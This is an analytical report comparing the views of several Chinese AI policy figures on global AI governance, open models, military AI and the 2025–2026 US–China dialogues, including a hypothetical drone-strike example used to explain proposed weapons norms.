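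In a November 2025 lecture at Peking University, summarised in Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*, Zeng warned that global AI governance was at risk of failure. He thought countries could agree on specific solutions, such as compatible technical standards for privacy, and did not need a single model of regulation. He also wanted data used by AI systems to stay in its country of origin and called for restraint in high-risk applications. He considers the UN the only legitimate body in which all countries are fairly represented, and thinks it should coordinate other organisations without replacing them.

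Zeng and Fu both value the UN and national sovereignty, but Zeng gives regulators more specific tasks, such as setting privacy standards and requiring local data storage. These measures would do little about superintelligence, which worries him most and which he would address by slowing development.

Yao has explained why AI needs oversight but has proposed little of his own about how to provide it. He said in an interview, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025), that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. A computer scientist can often prove that a conventional algorithm gives the right answer for every possible input. With a large AI model, developers can only test a sample of inputs and hope that the model behaves similarly on the rest. Yao called for stronger safety governance and recommended Shanghai as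 an international centre for it, but he proposed no particular rule. His detailed demands on governments appear only in joint statements.

### The official position in 2026

The Chinese leadership supports both openness and control. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, his July speech to the World AI Conference, Xi (2026) urged countries to "encourage open source" and to ensure that AI is always under human control through laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. His closing call for measures against loss of control resembles the language of AI safety researchers, but Webster cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who cautions that "control" in such speeches means more than preventing an AI system from going rogue.

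The conference's closing document, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), is more specific. It supports open source "in a responsible manner", tells leading companies to develop AI with prudence, and endorses "agile governance". Xue was using that phrase in Washington three months earlier, so he cannot have borrowed it from the statement. Fu's essay lists agile governance among the principles that a national committee issued after its creation in 2019. Xue chaired the committee at the time and may have helped bring the phrase into official use, but Fu does not say who proposed it.

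Officials have not settled how open the best models should be. Webster argues that Xi's speech left the balance undecided. According to Quartz (2026), the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to top models, including open ones. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Chen Bing, a legal scholar, for three levels of control. Under it, developers could release basic models after filing with regulators, advanced models would need a security assessment, and the most sensitive models would generally stay closed. It was still a proposal in August 2026.

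Cheung and Wang also give reasons for official support of open models that Fu mostly leaves out. China has far less computing power than the United States, and open release lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models. It also helps Chinese chipmakers adapt their products, and gives ministries and the military models they can run offline, which no foreign supplier can cut off. Companies have commercial motives, too. ByteDance keeps its main models closed, and Alibaba has held back some of its best. Fu was right that most Chinese start-ups favoured openness, but a shared belief in benefiting humanity only partly explains their behaviour.

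The main institutional result of China's policy is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July to help developing countries build and govern AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting on Global AI* (2026) says that every country may join. However, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) notes that the founders include no major Western democracy and that WAICO works alongside the UN rather than within it. Xue rejected the suggestion that WAICO might replace the UN. He told *People's Daily* that the UN supplies legitimacy through its 193 members, while WAICO turns ideas into action. WAICO's focus on infrastructure and training supports his description so far. Fu's essay does not mention WAICO.

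Of the four, Fu is closest to the official position in both content and wording. Xue is also close to it but has his own account of how regulation should work. Zeng shares the government's support for the UN and for aid to developing countries, but his wish to slow down fits poorly with a policy of spreading AI through every industry. Yao has used the bluntest language. Singer and colleagues report that he said at the state-backed World AI Conference in 2024, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He also signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, which goes beyond anything in Xi's speech.

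### Fu as a channel to Beijing

A sceptic could say that Fu tells foreigners little they could not read in a government document, and her essay supports this. It credits "President Xi Jinping's Thought on Diplomacy" with guiding China's AI governance and then lists official initiatives. Her defence of open models was also consistent with official policy. Webster traces the official phrase "open source and openness" to the government's 2017 AI plan, and Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* reports that Premier Li Qiang promoted open source at the 2025 World AI Conference, five months after the Paris panel.

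Like Fu, Xue praises the leadership. Fudan University (2026) quotes him as saying that four questions in Xi's July speech were precisely the ones that researchers everywhere needed to study. Scholars with government roles in China often speak this way, but in the same month Xue also described loss of control and a possible pause. His public remarks contain more ideas that are not already policy than Fu's do.

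Fu's closeness to policy makes her useful to foreigners, who can hear from her what Beijing is likely to accept and ask her about things that documents don't cover. The best evidence is her announcement in Paris that CnAISDA had government support, five months before an official publicly confirmed it. In the meantime, her announcement could help foreign safety institutes work out whom to approach in China.

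It is harder to show that she carries foreign concerns back to Beijing. Singer and colleagues say Chinese academics often bring policy ideas to senior leaders. They think the people around CnAISDA may have influenced Xi's thinking, but they do not trace any particular decision to Fu.

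## Military AI and US–China cooperation: the record of the dialogues

Fu's longest-running work on AI is a series of unofficial talks with Americans, initially about weapons. The talks produced her most detailed argument about AI. They also give some idea of what unofficial contact can achieve when official contact is rare. The US and Chinese governments held no formal talks on AI between May 2024 and September 2026.

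### The CISS–Brookings talks

Fu's centre, CISS, and the Brookings Institution opened their track-two dialogue in Beijing in October 2019. They met again in Munich in February 2020 and online that October, each time for a day, and kept the discussions confidential until the end of the year. Fu and Allen then published separate accounts side by side in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020). John Allen, then president of Brookings, is a retired Marine general who commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan.

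Allen listed four topics:

- **Off-limits targets:** whether to bar AI-enabled weapons from attacking certain targets or operating in certain areas
- **Proportionality and human oversight:** how to keep attacks in proportion and people in charge, so that a conflict does not escalate by accident
- **Off-limits data:** whether to limit the data used to train these weapons, and whether states should agree not to corrupt each other's data
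- **Norm-building:** what part the two countries should play in writing international rules

Both teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons must comply with existing international law. In particular, they must distinguish military from civilian targets and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. The teams wanted developers as well as operators to be responsible for this. They also agreed on "appropriate" human oversight, a word that leaves open how much is enough. Allen added that these were the experts' views and not necessarily those of their governments.

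By June 2026 there had been 14 rounds of dialogue, according to a CISS report by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The project's publications include three reports on terminology. These may matter because two governments could both promise "human control" while one means that a person approves every strike and the other means only that a person switched the system on.

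In her essay on major-power responsibility, Fu calls the project's progress encouraging and cites shared norms, such as a ban on using AI-enabled weapons against nuclear power plants and large dams. She does not name any government decision that came out of the talks. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people must always control nuclear weapons, but it is unclear whether the track-two talks contributed to that agreement.

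### Fu's case against a total ban

In her half of the 2020 publication, Fu disagreed with experts who wanted to ban all weapons that can find and kill people on their own. She thought that a global consensus would be hard to reach and that negotiations would drag on, while AI was developing so fast that its military use was "all but inevitable". She concluded that states should apply existing law and agree on ways to reduce the risks.

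Fu saw several obstacles to using AI weapons lawfully. Technical defects could make it hard to limit a strike, and biased or contaminated data could mislead commanders. Machines also lack human intuition and a sense of responsibility, and they can hardly tell which attacks are necessary or proportionate. She therefore wanted human commanders to keep the initiative and states to set a threshold for human involvement.

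The Chinese participants proposed a five-level scale that could help define such a threshold. The levels were semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. Fu did not define them, but the names resemble those engineers use for self-driving cars. A conditionally automated car drives itself but a person must take over when asked, while a fully automated car needs no human driver.

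Two states could adopt this scale's five definitions and still disagree about whether to prohibit weapons at the fifth level. Fu did not say which levels, if any, she would prohibit. Her claim that military use of AI is inevitable is also open to challenge. It looked unstoppable partly because the United States and China, the states best placed to restrain it, were both pursuing it. Allen was more hopeful. He wrote that a runaway arms race was not inevitable, but that restraints would be harder to agree on once armed forces had built AI into their plans.

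China's official position in 2026 is close to Fu's in one respect. In June its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that military use of AI had become an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). But he also said that all "relevant" weapon systems should remain under human control at all times. Taken strictly, this would rule out the top level of the 2020 scale.

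### An illustration: a drone near a dam

To illustrate the four topics, suppose an AI-guided drone is hunting a missile launcher parked 200 metres below a large dam.

A rule on off-limits targets would protect the dam, but it would protect the launcher only if it also covered the surrounding area. A five-kilometre exclusion zone would make the drone turn back, but it would also give the defending army a safe place to park its launchers. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions partly addresses this problem by restricting attacks on military targets near a dam if the attacks could release the water and kill many civilians. China has joined that treaty and the United States has not, so applying existing law would mean somewhat different things to the two countries.

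Proportionality requires someone to compare the value of destroying one launcher with the danger of drowning the people downstream. The drone's software may put the chance that the object is a launcher at 94 percent, but a commander still has to decide whether the attack is worth the risk. If the enemy jams the radio link, a conditionally automated drone would have to break off the attack, while a fully automated one could continue.

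The drone's training data could cause a different error. If the developers used few pictures of dams, the software might mistake a gatehouse for a launcher. An enemy might also have planted mislabelled pictures in the data to confuse the drone, and could accidentally cause a strike on its own dam. Both sides would gain from agreeing not to plant such pictures, although neither could easily check that the other was keeping the agreement.

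Norms would matter most after an accident. If the drone hit the dam by mistake, the attacking government would need a quick way to explain this, and the other government would need a reason to believe it. The five levels would help only if the attacker could prove which level the drone had been operating at, and that level might depend on a software setting. In her later essay, Fu repeats a related worry from the book by Kissinger and his co-authors that physical weapons leave traces inspectors can find, while AI programs can be written and run on any networked computer.

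### Zeng, Xue and Yao on weapons

Zeng focuses on who makes the decision. At Senator Sanders's meeting on Capitol Hill in April 2026, he recalled raising the danger of AI controlling nuclear weapons in his 2023 briefing to the UN Security Council. He said there was no reason to hand such decisions to AI, because even current AI is hard to control. The full transcript is in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

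He also said at the meeting that people could lose control of AI by giving it the decision, or by failing to see whether, when and how to step in, for example because the system works too fast. The five-level scale does not fully account for the second danger. A commander who has three seconds to approve a strike on the launcher is formally in charge, but has no time to notice the dam. Any useful definition of the levels would have to cover the time and information the person has, as well as the tasks the machine performs.

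Fu's and Zeng's positions here are compatible. Zeng was speaking mainly of nuclear weapons and Fu of AI-enabled weapons in general, and both want people to make the important decisions. Zeng states this as a principle, while Fu looks for rules that armed forces might accept.

Xue's and Yao's positions on autonomous weapons are unclear. The red lines they signed in Beijing bar AI systems from helping to design weapons of mass destruction, a separate issue from weapons that select their own targets. On Capitol Hill, Xue spoke right after Zeng's remarks on nuclear weapons, but he talked about US–China relations. Researchers at Yao's institutes have tested how language models behave in simulated crises, but their results do not show what rules Yao would favour.

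Sun (2026), a colleague of Fu's, applies reasoning like hers to nuclear weapons. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, he calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and suggests examining the systems step by step to find red lines that both sides could accept. He also suggests that the two governments build on principles they already share before attempting substantive military talks. Fu has not been quoted as endorsing either proposal.

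### Fu's exchange with Kissinger

Fu believes that cooperation will largely decide whether people can control AI. By her account, this belief goes back to a conversation with Henry Kissinger in 2019, but her accounts of that conversation differ. Her February 2025 newspaper article connects it with the China Development Forum. In that version, Kissinger asks for the Chinese view of AI safety, and Fu replies with her prediction that division would favour the machines. Her essay places the conversation at the New Economy Forum in November. There, Fu asks whether the two countries will use technology for the good of humanity or to weaken each other, and Kissinger answers that the fundamental issue is whether they are becoming true adversaries. The essay does not include her prediction about machines.

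The New Economy Forum is the more likely setting, since the essay gives the month and the China Development Forum normally meets in March. The two accounts may describe different parts of one conversation. But both are Fu's recollections, and the wording of her prediction varies. Zhao reported that she said in Paris that the probability of the machine winning would be "high", which is stronger than "more likely", the phrase in her article.

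Fu does not explain how division would help the machines. One plausible way is that rivals would cut safety tests short to deploy first and hide failures that the other side could have learned from.

Fu has come to blame the United States more directly for the division. In 2020, writing with Allen, she spoke of a "window of opportunity" and asked the two governments to start official discussions. By 2025 she was saying that "consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress" had damaged trust between the two countries. She did not mention anything China might have done to damage it. She regretted the loss of trust partly because she thought the two countries had complementary strengths, with American companies leading in cutting-edge research and China in practical applications.

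In the essay, Fu goes further and accuses "the sitting U.S. administration" of impeding China's technological development and of showing little willingness to discuss international AI governance. It is unclear which administration she means. The essay mentions Chinese documents from September 2025, when Donald Trump was president, but the latest American event mentioned near the accusation dates from May 2023, under Joe Biden. She also describes the European Union as still "advancing" its AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. Fu probably reused an older text and added newer material on China.

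The accusation was out of date by May 2024, when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI, if it was aimed at Biden's government, and events in 2026 made it out of date if it was aimed at Trump's. The essay itself lists dialogue with the United States among China's achievements. It is therefore poor evidence of what Fu thinks of the recent talks.

### Xue and Zeng on Capitol Hill

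Xue and Zeng joined Sanders's meeting from China. Sanders asked Xue how countries could cooperate despite their rivalry, which Xue had once called "the big elephant in the room".

Xue began by rejecting the "inaccurate narrative" of an AI race between the United States and China. He said a disruptive innovation could put companies from other countries in the lead, so the real contest was among companies worldwide to build models that were good and safe. His view is doubtful as a description of 2026, because the leading companies were mostly American and Chinese, and American officials spoke openly of staying ahead. It works better as advice, since governments that think they are in a race will see every safety measure as a delay.

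He then proposed "safe zones", areas where the two countries could work together because both would benefit. His reason was that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". The records differ slightly on what the zones would cover. In the Pekingnology transcript, he mentions safety standards, technology and protocols. The version published by his institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG, has "protocols for emergencies", and I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) adds mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risk. The institute may have used his prepared notes or edited his answers. He also wanted the two countries to help poorer countries gain access to AI.

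Like Fu, Xue sees geopolitics as an obstacle, but he listed it last of three reasons why international efforts had fallen short, after uncertainty about the risks and the slow pace of governance compared with technology. He did not blame either government. His proposed safe zones would also require less of the two governments than what Fu argues for, because the zones could exist while the countries remained rivals. Fu also wants safety kept apart from rivalry, but in her account this depends largely on Washington changing course.

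Zeng said the world already had a consensus on keeping AI away from nuclear decisions, and now needed measures that were technically feasible and that societies could accept. He also said that he, Xue and Max Tegmark had taken part "all together" in the statement against superintelligence, which suggests that Zeng and Xue both signed it, as Yao did.

The meeting drew hostile reactions in Washington. A *Washington Post* editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Less than five months later, Bessent led the American side in talks with China that covered AI.

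### The government talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume government talks on AI. The first session took place in New York on 20 September, as part of wider trade negotiations. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) names Vice Premier He Lifeng as head of the Chinese delegation. Mueller (2026), in *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, reported that AI was on the agenda. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva meeting had taken place two years earlier, so this was the first dialogue only under the trade mechanism.

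Xi then visited Washington, where the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they would speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese announcement quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still uses "AI". More seriously, it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

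The next round was due in November. The commentary account Yuyuan Tantian, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, cited a person close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that there had been too little time in September to discuss details. The account expected the two sides to discuss how to classify risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to give other countries a voice. Bessent also hoped to exchange standards for testing large models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

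Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent described a more specific agreement in a television interview the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes him as saying first that people should be involved in "any military decisions" and then only in "major" actions. The narrower wording might not cover a single drone strike near a dam. Such an agreement would extend the principle of human control beyond nuclear weapons, but the interview is weak evidence of its terms.

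It is unclear whether the separate November round took place. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin. Abiri argued that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. All four Chinese figures had asked for such requirements in the Venice statement two years earlier.

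These events are evidence against the strongest version of Fu's complaint, that American restrictions leave little room for cooperation. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders still discussed AI safety. This is closer to what Xue had proposed. But the results so far are modest, and Fu could fairly blame mistrust for that.

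Fu's colleague Xiao Qian had warned about this before the September talks. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she asked governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. She suggested starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, because a government that distrusts its rival may mistake a technical failure for an attack. She criticised Washington's restrictions, but also wrote that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda and had left the United States to shape much of the discussion. Fu is less critical of Beijing in her article and her essay. No comment by Fu on the 2026 government talks has been found.
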